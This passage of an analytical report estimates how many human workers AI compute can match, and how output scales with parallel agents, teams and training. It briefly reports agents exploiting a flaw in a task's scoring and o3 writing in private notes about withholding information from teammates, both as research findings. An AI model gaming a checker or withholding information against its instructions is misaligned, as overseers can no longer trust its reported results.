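OpenAI's stock of compute, on which the 7 million figure depends, has also grown. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but a later Epoch AI estimate is about 1.7 million for the end of 2025. With the same model and the same split between training and inference, 7 million would become 11 million. If OpenAI's compute then grew as fast as its spending on compute, which Epoch AI estimates is tripling each year, the figure would reach about 33 million by the end of 2026. But OpenAI has since released newer models, so the 2025 exchange rate between compute and workers may no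 longer hold.

Even for a single model, the rate depends on which tokens people count. Milkweed quotes figures from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, where agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run. If one such run counted as a day's work, 19 trillion tokens would match 38 million workers counting only output tokens, but 640,000 counting all tokens. Much of the input was presumably repeated context that a provider can cache, so the actual computation is between what the two totals suggest.

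### Why the exchange rate moves

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and developers can often improve the answers by letting a model write more. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this reduces the number of copies a company can run at once. A company can use the chips that trained a new model to run copies of it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that there could be millions. But if the model's new abilities depend on a hundredfold increase in inference per task, the chips can work on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. For OpenAI, the figure would fall from 7 million workers to 70,000.

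In practice the loss would usually be smaller, because users can choose how much inference to spend on each task. Ord's example is spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on easier questions. If one task in a hundred gets 1,000 times the normal amount, average inference per task rises 11-fold, and the same compute can complete about 9 per cent as many tasks.

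Ord also expects the first human-level systems to cost more to run if they need more inference. A system that needs ten times as much inference may cost up to ten times as much to run, so the earliest ones could cost more than the people they might replace. Companies would then have less reason to deploy many of them straight away.

Better models, by contrast, let the same compute match more workers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If the price difference reflects a larger model, the same chips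 could support only about three times as many workers on these problems.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold over a year. Developers lower the cost by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more briefly and serving each token with less computation. Cheaper hardware also contributes, but it does so by letting a budget cover more chips, without getting more work from each chip. The fall may be smaller in ordinary use than on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do unusually well on tests and to be less reliable elsewhere.

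Ord and Epoch AI mostly describe an ability at different times, since it can be expensive when it first appears and cheap two years later. The size of the AI workforce depends on whether users keep the old ability at the lower price or move to the newest model. Milkweed forecast that falling costs would raise AI capacity from 1 per cent of the world's knowledge workers in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026. The 2026 blog post puts it at 0.7 per cent and argues that, for now, companies are using efficiency gains for better models rather than cheaper AI workers. The two calculations differ too much for a clean test, but the later one shows no sign of a tenfold increase.

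### What an AI hour costs

At 2025 prices, AI was far cheaper than a person on the tasks it could complete. Epoch AI compares $1 to $10 of GPT-5 output with $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's time. The RE-Bench runs that Milkweed cites cost about $123 each, while METR paid its human experts about $1,855 for the same eight hours. Neither comparison includes the cost of checking the AI's work.

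*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) found that the advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Ord used a METR chart relating spending to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. He divided cost by time horizon to get an hourly rate and compared it with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

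| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its most economical | $13 where its progress levelled off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its most economical | $350 on 90-minute tasks |

These rates are probably too high. Ord warns that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, based on an older and more expensive one, so the true costs could be several times lower. Dividing the whole budget by the time horizon also prices a typical task as if it were one of the hardest, because a generous budget raises a model's horizon partly by letting it finish a few tasks much longer than that horizon. The pattern of diminishing returns is more convincing than the dollar figures. People's output in METR's tests rose roughly in line with the hours they worked, while every model eventually reached a point where extra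 spending achieved little.

Prices from early 2026 are similar to those for 2025. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives a monthly cost of $691 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $864 for GPT-5.4 and $1,440 for Claude Opus 4.6, or about $4 to $9 an hour for an agent that runs 160 hours a month. These prices are per hour of running time, in which an agent might do several hours of human work or none. The post puts the underlying cost of chips, buildings and power at only $125 a month, so competition could lower prices a lot even without better hardware.

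METR (2026) provides more telling evidence in *Expenditure Horizon*, which examines the budget at which a human becomes better value than an agent. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, but stressed that this number is very uncertain.

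According to The Decoder, METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record set in March 2026. The budget at which people became better value ranged from $0 for the worst model, which was never the better choice, to $3,300 for the best, or the price of about 22 human hours. The starting point was already highly optimised, so further progress was hard for anyone. Still, an agent that costs $5 an hour is poor value if its hundredth hour produces nothing, and exchange rates based on short tasks don't measure this.

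### Different tasks, different headcounts

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, avoids a single exchange rate by giving each task its own compute requirement. The number of AI workers on task i is

N_i = C_i ÷ R_i,

where C_i is the inference compute that society assigns to the task and R_i is the compute needed to do one person's work on it for a year. Tasks run from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. If the AI system has had enough training for the task, the default requirement is

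R_i = 10^(15 + 9i) operations per year.

The bottom of the scale comes from software that recognises printed characters. At about a million operations per character and 20 characters per second, a year's work takes 6 × 10^14 operations, which Epoch AI rounds up to 10^15. The top comes from the brain, which at 10^15 operations per second performs 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. Epoch AI raises this to 10^24 because brains are very efficient. Both ends are rough guesses, and Epoch AI allows for each to be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

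GATE assumes that the world had 10^28 operations a year available for inference at the start of 2025. The next table gives the number of human workers this compute would match if all of it went to a single task.

| Position of task | Operations per worker per year | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| 0.25 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 56 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 320 million |
| 0.75 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 1.8 million |
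| 1 | 10^24 | 10,000 |

Most of these workers are hypothetical, since the model starts with only 10 per cent of tasks automated. But the spread explains much of the disagreement between the earlier methods. Estimating the number of workers from the brain's compute means treating every task as close to the hardest. GPT-5's work on METR's tasks took about 2 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations per working year, which would put it a little above the middle of the scale.

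When a job contains several tasks, averaging the headcounts for each task is a poor way to estimate how many workers the compute can match. Suppose an insurer uses AI both to read claim forms, at 10^17 operations per worker per year, and to settle disputed claims, at 10^22. With 10^25 operations a year, it could have 100 million form readers or 1,000 dispute handlers. If it needs equal numbers of both, it can have just under 1,000 of each, because the disputes take nearly all the compute. The average of the two headcounts, about 50 million, is far too high.

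The requirement rises further if the AI system has had too little training for a task. By default, GATE multiplies R_i by the square of the shortfall, up to a limit of 100,000. If settling disputes needs ten times the training compute the largest model has received, each dispute handler needs 100 times as much inference, the same increase as in Ord's example. The insurer's chips can then support only 10 dispute handlers instead of 1,000. Once a developer completes a training run ten times as large, the same chips can support 1,000 again.

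## How output grows when many agents run in parallel

The amount of output that a given number of AI agents can produce in parallel depends on how the work is divided among them. An insurer with enough chips to run 1,000 AI dispute handlers can settle 1,000 times as many disputes as it could with one, as long as the disputes are independent. If it assigns all 1,000 to a single dispute, the result may be little better than two or three would achieve.

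If agents do unrelated jobs, output grows in proportion to their number. If they all attempt the same job, only the best attempt counts. If they divide one job into parts, the gain is limited because some steps must wait for others and coordination takes effort.

### Unrelated jobs

When agents can finish each item without looking at the rest, doubling both the agents and the chips they run on doubles output. For example, twice as many agents can plan twice as many family weekends in Lisbon in the same time, because no agent needs anything from another. The same applies to translating manuals or checking invoices when each one can be handled separately.

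The value of the output may grow more slowly than the number of finished jobs. A company usually fixes the worst faults in its software first, so extra agents work on faults that hardly anyone notices. People can also limit output. A manager who takes five minutes to approve each piece of work can approve 96 in an eight-hour day, whether her agents produce 100 or 10,000.

### Many attempts at one job

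Suppose a firm wants the fastest version of a program. It can set 100 agents to work separately and keep the fastest result, a method researchers call best-of-N sampling. An extra attempt never makes the result worse, because the firm can discard it. But the faster the best version so far, the less likely the next attempt is to beat it.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score depends on their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, but only σ affects how much extra attempts add. (Here σ measures how much the scores vary and has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution.) The best of N attempts is usually close to the level that only one attempt in N exceeds. The chance that a normal score lies more than u standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−u²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives

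e^(−u²/2) = 1/N, so u = √(2 ln N),

and therefore

expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N).

The shortcut leaves out a factor that makes high scores even rarer, so it overstates the gain. The true multiplier of σ, a_N, has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such gains extend on 12 long tasks, ranging from structural design to finding security flaws in a browser. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, for 12 hours, or six on the browser task, and each task had about 100 separate runs. On one task, training a program to classify the points of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The last column of the table applies the exact multiplier to this mean and standard deviation.

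| Attempts | √(2 ln N) | Exact multiplier a_N | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 52.1 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 58.8 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 70.3 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 74.1 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 81.7 |
| 200 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 84.5 |

The formula predicts that the first nine extra attempts add 18 points and the next 90 add only 11. The measured scores were close to these predictions, at 69.1 for the best of ten agents and 81.5 for the best of 100. Across all 12 tasks, 50 agents achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the gain from 100 agents, compared with the 90 per cent that the formula predicts for normally distributed scores.

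A firm could also let one agent work for longer, but on the network task this raised the average score only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Running two separate agents for six hours each used the same computing time, and the better of the two scored 57.6 on average. Wang and colleagues tested this on only one task, and they took the six-hour scores from the midpoint of 12-hour runs. An agent given only six hours might have divided its time differently.

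### Why repeated attempts need a checker

The gain from extra attempts depends on being able to tell which one is best. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, a program scored the work. A firm with no way to compare attempts would have to choose one at random, and its average score would be μ regardless of the number of attempts.

Most real checks are somewhere in between. Suppose the checker's scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and both follow normal distributions. The attempt with the highest checked score then has an expected true quality of

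μ + r × σ × a_N.

With r = 0.5, 100 attempts improve the result about as much as six attempts with a perfect checker. More attempts also make it more likely that one of them will exploit a flaw in the checker. On two tasks, Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs in which agents found a known way to cheat the scoring.

Checking agents' attempts also takes compute, sometimes more than making them. In one task, agents had to write a fast program for an AI chip. Running 100 agents at once required 40 H200 chips for the model and 100 H100 chips to test the agents' programs.

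When there is no checker, a firm can average the agents' answers or hold a vote, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse this mathematically. Let v be the variance of one agent's error and c the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The error of an average over N agents then has a variance of

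v × (c + (1 − c)/N).

If c is 0.2, averaging ten agents removes 72 per cent of the variance and averaging 100 removes 79 per cent. No number of agents can remove more than 80 per cent, because the agents all share the remaining error.

### Small teams, separate agents and one large team

Agents working on the same task can also help each other. Wang and colleagues organised 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. Nobody assigned the work, and each agent had its own workspace, but team members shared a forum where they could post what they had tried and how it had scored.

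On average over the 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27 per cent higher than the best of 100 separate agents. One task, filling gaps in a mathematical proof written for the proof checker Lean, raised this average a lot with a gain of 188 per cent. The median gain was about 13 per cent, and separate agents did better on two tasks. The table gives the scores for five of the 12 tasks. Each task has its own scale, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

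| Task | One agent, average | Best of 100 agents | One team of ten, average | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points of a network | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a proof | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Fast chip program, first task | 7.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Fast chip program, second task | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

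The best-of-N formula helps to explain why teams usually won. If a firm divides a budget of B agents into teams of k, it gets B/k attempts, and

expected best score ≈ μ_k + σ_k × √(2 ln(B/k)),

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation for a team of that size. Going from 100 attempts to ten lowers the exact multiplier from 2.51 to 1.54. If teams and single agents vary equally, a team of ten therefore needs an average score at least 0.97 standard deviations higher to be worth its cost. On the network task its average was 2.3 standard deviations higher. On the first chip task, the average team of ten did better than the best of 100 separate agents.

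A team was of little use on the second chip task because almost every attempt failed, so the members had few discoveries to share. On the advertising task, even ten separate agents came close to the best score that any method reached, which left little for teamwork to add.

A single team of 100 counts as one attempt, so the second term in the formula is zero and the result depends only on how well a team of that size performs on average. Wang and colleagues tested teams of this size on four tasks. On all four, one team of 100 scored lower than one team of 64, and ten teams of ten outscored the team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that did not communicate.

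They attribute the decline to copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on a good idea, but it can leave nearly everyone in a large team working on variations of the same solution. The evidence for the largest teams is thin, since each task had at most two runs with 100 agents. The agents' forum listed only the newest and unread posts, so its design may account for part of the decline.

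Teams helped less when Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams stayed ahead of separate agents on three tasks, although their lead on one of these shrank from 11 per cent with ten agents to 2 per cent with 100. The two methods tied on three others. Separate agents led slightly on the proof and led on the browser task until both methods reached the maximum score.

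An owner can also choose between many copies of a small model and a few copies of a large one. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. When both had a budget equal to the cost of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. The large model scored high, but its results varied little between runs, so running it more times added little.

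### One job split into parts

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. Nine of those hours consist of steps that different agents could do at the same time, and the last hour is a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the most that extra agents can speed up such a job:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n),

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of agents.

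| Share that can run in parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

With 100 agents, the ten-hour job takes about 65 minutes. The parallel work takes a little more than five minutes, and 99 agents are idle for the remaining hour.

A company can reduce or avoid this waste by giving the agents more work. If it has 100 such jobs, it can give one to each agent and finish them all in ten hours, with no agent left idle. Amdahl's law limits how quickly agents can finish one job of a fixed size, not how much work they can do in total. The company can also take on a bigger job. If the parallel part grows with the number of agents while the chain still takes an hour, 100 agents can do 90 times as much in ten hours as one agent could. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's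 law.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed data or drew an image in code. Each job had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. In the most parallel version 18 were independent, in the mixed version ten were, and in the most serial version 16 depended on one another. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

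When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the most parallel jobs gained most and the most serial ones hardly gained at all, which is the order the law predicts. But the average speedup on the most parallel jobs was only 2.19, against a theoretical limit that rises from 1.8 for two agents to 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude's results were not significantly below the limit.

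One reason a team can fall short of the speedup predicted by Amdahl's law is that the law assumes all agents finish their shares at the same time. In practice, the team has to wait for its slowest agent. In a typical round with fixed assignments, the slowest agent took 2.6 seconds longer than the average one. The delay was 1.4 seconds when agents could choose their own subtasks, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not started.

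Teams of agents that chose their own subtasks did worse than teams with fixed assignments. Their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36, so a typical self-organised team took longer than a single agent. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with four. Agents in these teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work, and started on functions before the parts they depended on existed. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything.

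Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of coordination. If every agent can write to every other, five agents form ten possible pairs, while 100 agents form 4,950. Even a small cost per agent can make a larger team slower. Suppose one hour of a ten-hour job can't be divided, and each agent adds 36 seconds of messages and merging, or 0.1 per cent of the original working time. The speedup is then 5.0 with ten agents, peaks at about 6.3 with 30, and falls to 4.8 with 100.

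For an owner of chips, token use matters as much as finishing time. On the most serial jobs, teams with fixed assignments used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. The owner would have got far more work done with those tokens by giving each agent a separate job.

### Sharing a fixed budget among several agents

Most comparisons between teams and single agents give the team more compute. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same compute budget, tools and instructions. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed them. In the third, they debated as equals. The fourth had both a coordinator and direct discussion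 between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives results for each type of task. The last two columns show how much higher or lower a team's success rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
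|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides easily into parts. One agent can read news about regulation, another can read a company's official filings, and a third can read reports on its operations. A coordinator can then combine what they find. In the *Minecraft* tasks, each step changes what is possible next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and had a second check a materials list that everyone could already see, so only the third did anything useful. With a fixed computation budget, the extra messages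 left less for planning.

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, dividing a fixed amount of compute among several agents led to a loss of 0.3 per cent compared with letting one agent use it all. Additional compute may still help, because this comparison held the total fixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each extra agent added 12 hours of computation.

Kim and colleagues found that the single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once it passed about 45 per cent, more agents were unlikely to improve the result. This rule predicted the direction of the effect in 94 per cent of cases on the software and command-line tasks. But some teams did slightly better on office tasks, even though the single agent's success rate there was 63 per cent. The effect of that rate is also hard to separate from the effect of task structure, because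 the *Minecraft* tasks were sequential and above the threshold, while financial analysis was divisible and below it. Six types of task are too few to fully settle which matters more.

Liu and colleagues offer another reason why a team of agents can lose information that its members have. Suppose that each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three independent agents is right 57.5 per cent of the time, and accuracy can rise further if groups of three pass their results upwards and vote again at each level. But agents communicate through short summaries, which can misstate a result. Here, if more than one message in six is wrong, each level loses more accuracy through these errors than it gains from the vote, and a tall enough hierarchy ends up no better than a coin toss. This threshold is lower when agents tend to make the same mistakes.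 Liu and colleagues tested their theory on simulated votes rather than real agents, so their results don't show how often real hierarchies fail in this way.

Results on managers are also mixed. A coordinator produced the best results in financial analysis, and assigning subtasks in advance helped Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams. But results got worse when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of each team. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. This is probably because a coordinator is useful when the parts of a task are distinct and somebody has to combine them, whereas in Wang and colleagues' tasks all the agents were looking for a better solution to the same problem, and the workers had to wait for the manager to pass on each other's discoveries.

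### From ten agents to twenty

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examined what happens when a cooperating group doubles in size. In its simulated company, each agent held some pieces of information and had to collect four particular pieces to complete a task. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and each had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. With perfect cooperation, ten agents could complete 204 tasks in 20 rounds and 20 agents 400, so the set-up allowed output to nearly double.

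| Model | Tasks per agent, 10 agents | Tasks per agent, 20 agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 14.6 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.2 | 10.2 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 10.3 | 9.4 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | −52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 | 6.1 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.4 | −13% |
| o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.2 | 1.4 | +14% |

Output per agent fell for six of the eight models, though total output rose for all but DeepSeek-R1. Results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini varied too much between runs for their exact changes to mean much. Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper decline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency" falling from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent, for example. But they seem to have calculated the two numbers differently. The first is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second equals total tasks divided by 400.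 If both are measured against perfect cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 79 to 73 per cent.

Some of the losses were already present in smaller groups. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the possible output with ten agents, although it did very well when the researchers automated the sharing of information. In 39 per cent of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or bargaining with it. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may not share their faults.

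*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested up to 32 agents on building eight web applications, such as a library catalogue and a ticket-booking site. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The initial fall is weak evidence of efficiency, because agents sharing a job of fixed size each have less to do. The later rise is more informative, because each agent used more tokens even though its share of the job was still shrinking. Total token use increased throughout as agents were added.

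### Large software projects

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini describes a much larger project. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99 per cent of most standard compiler tests. It still needed GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off.

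The agents generated 140 million output tokens. In METR's short software tasks, a day of human work corresponded to 0.8 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, the agents' output corresponds to 18 to 175 days of human work, at a cost of about $110 to $1,100 per day. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from GPT-5 working on much shorter tasks.

Carlini's agents had no manager. Each one claimed a task by creating a file named after it, and the software that stored the shared code stopped a second agent from claiming the same task. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since every agent could choose a different failure. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's repairs.

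To get round this, Carlini compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different faults in different files. In terms of Amdahl's law, this change in how the agents tested their work raised p. It was possible only because a reliable compiler already existed to compare against. Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback, because agents with a faulty test would have solved the wrong problem.

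The programming-tool company Cursor has run bigger groups of agents. Lin says in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that an early attempt to build a web browser "fell far short of polished software". In July 2026 the company reported a second project, in which agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its documentation. According to The Decoder, this cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models. The cheapest version used an expensive model to plan and a cheap one to do most of the work. Cursor makes the cheap model, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

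Reorganising the agents reduced conflicts between their changes and, more importantly, greatly reduced redundant work. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a set of notes on the project, reports that conflicts fell from more than 70,000 to fewer than 1,000 under a new arrangement in which planners recorded their decisions in shared design documents and a separate agent settled conflicts. The number of changes also fell, from 68,000 to 1,000, so conflicts per change may not have fallen much. With one combination of models, the finished program shrank from 64,305 lines to 9,908, while its test results were as good or better. Measuring output in lines of code would therefore have made the worse arrangement look six times as productive.

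### Whether training will reduce the losses

Most of these teams used written instructions to coordinate their models, which may have had little practice at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this will change. Developers once improved answers by adding "let's think step by step" to a request, and later trained models to reason without being asked. In the same way, they could train models to decide how many copies to start, how to divide a task and how to avoid conflicts.

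Running agents in parallel can produce large gains. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude agents did 90 per cent better than a single agent, although it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Teams can also save some computation. If one agent does five subtasks in a row, the text from the first four stays in its context while it works on the fifth. If each subtask takes 20,000 tokens, five separate agents need a fifth as much computation for attention as one agent that builds up a context of 100,000 tokens, before counting any messages between them.

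Yadav and colleagues' results suggest that better habits could quickly remove some losses. Adding three short rules (ask for what you need, send what others request, submit finished work at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output, and a small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled o3's. Neither change made the models more capable at the underlying work. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study developed useful habits on their own. On the groundwater task, after one agent began to announce its experiments before running them, 88 per cent of its teammates did the same.

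Epoch AI's argument was a forecast, and the later experiments do not test it properly. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues' teams of 100 agents still did worse than teams of 64, but the agents ran on a small open-weight model, so these results are a poor guide to what a leading developer could achieve with training. A fair test would compare the same model before and after it had learned to work in groups.

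Training might also reduce the need for teams. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent does well enough alone, and a better model that can do most of a task by itself would be past that point. The model's owner would then get more output by giving each copy a separate job, provided there were enough jobs.

When work has to be finished quickly, even agents that cooperate well will sometimes have to wait, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Agents that are better at planning may still find ways to shorten this chain of dependent steps, as Carlini did with the Linux kernel. If they cut the serial part of a job from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the maximum speedup would double from 10 times to 20 times, though 100 agents would reach only about 17 times.

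## How compute spent on training raises the output of every copy

A company with spare chips can train a better model instead of running more copies of the one it has. Training takes the same amount of compute however many copies the company later runs, and it raises the output of every copy. Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 copies of a model, each settling 10 disputes a day. If further training raises that to 12, the insurer settles 2,000 more disputes a day. With 10,000 copies, the same training would have added 20,000.

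An employer who pays to train one claims handler has to pay again to train the next, whereas training a model once improves every copy of it. Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI (2025) point out that developers can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could on training one person. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen.

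### Why twice the compute can give four times the output

Erdil and Besiroglu write an AI system's output as f(T, I), where T is the compute spent on training the model and I is the compute spent on running it. They assume that, for a given model, twice as many copies do twice as much work:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I,

where g(T) is the output per unit of inference from a model with training T. As with the insurer's disputes, this is reasonable when the jobs are unrelated.

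They also assume that a developer can replace training with inference at a constant rate. If it divides the training compute by some number x, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

If c = 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute to do the same work. If c = 2, it needs 100 times as much.

Since this holds for any x, we can choose x = T, which reduces the training compute to one unit:

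f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c).

Because output is proportional to inference, the right-hand side equals g(1) × I × T^c. The term g(1) is a fixed number, so

output is proportional to I × T^c.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. With c = 1 that is a factor of four, as in this example, where the compute is in units of 10^26 operations:

| Training | Inference | Total compute | Output |
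|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of a model and also make each copy better through more training, so its output can more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Adding a second earth with the same people and machines would only about double output. Human economies still have a weaker version of this effect, because twice as many researchers find better methods sooner.

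### How well the trade-off holds

Erdil and Besiroglu take c to be about 1, with substantial uncertainty. Their evidence includes an earlier Epoch AI report, written when GPT-4 was new, which measured how much inference compute extra training could replace. The last column of the table gives c, which is the logarithm of the inference factor divided by the logarithm of the training factor.

| Technique | Extra training | Inference it replaces | Implied c |
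|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller language model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 |
| Searching ahead in the board game Hex, strong play | 40-fold | 13-fold | 0.7 |
| Removing unneeded weights from an image model | 5-fold | 10-fold | 1.4 |
| Writing many programs, with costly checks | 10-fold | 30-fold | 1.5 |
| Searching ahead in Hex, weak play | 10-fold | 40-fold | 1.6 |
| Writing many programs, with cheap checks | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 |

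A value of 1 is a fair summary, but the spread matters because doubling all compute triples output if c is 0.6 and raises it eightfold if c is 2. The highest value comes from a narrow class of work, mainly programs and formal proofs, where a computer can easily test a million attempts. All these measurements are from older systems, so none directly measures c for the models companies use now.

The savings from each technique are also limited. In the table's first row, the developer trains a model a fifth of the size, so each token needs a fifth of the computation. The smaller model has to train on about 80 times as much text to perform as well as the larger one. Epoch AI estimated that a single technique could usually reduce training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, and a combination of techniques by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

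Erdil and Besiroglu show that the trade-off between training and inference can produce increasing returns without holding over a wide range. With c = 1, a company that doubles both training and inference gets the same output as the old model would produce with four times the original inference. The trade-off therefore only has to hold while the ratio of the two changes fourfold. Doubling both leaves the company's ratio unchanged, so it can repeat the step, provided that a similar trade-off exists at the larger scale.

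At some scale, more training will stop raising the output of each copy. In Hex, the trade-off between training and inference disappeared as the program approached perfect play. Every task also needs some minimum computation, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that producing an original token takes at least about one operation. With c = 1, each doubling of training halves the inference needed for a given job. GPT-5 probably used 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so 40 doublings would take it below one operation. The practical minimum must be much higher, and it differs between tasks. More training can do little for software that already reads printed characters almost perfectly, but it may help for a long time in scientific research.

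Epoch AI's automation model, GATE, has a limit of this kind. Its default penalty for too little training amounts to c = 2, and c drops to 0 once a model has enough training for the task.

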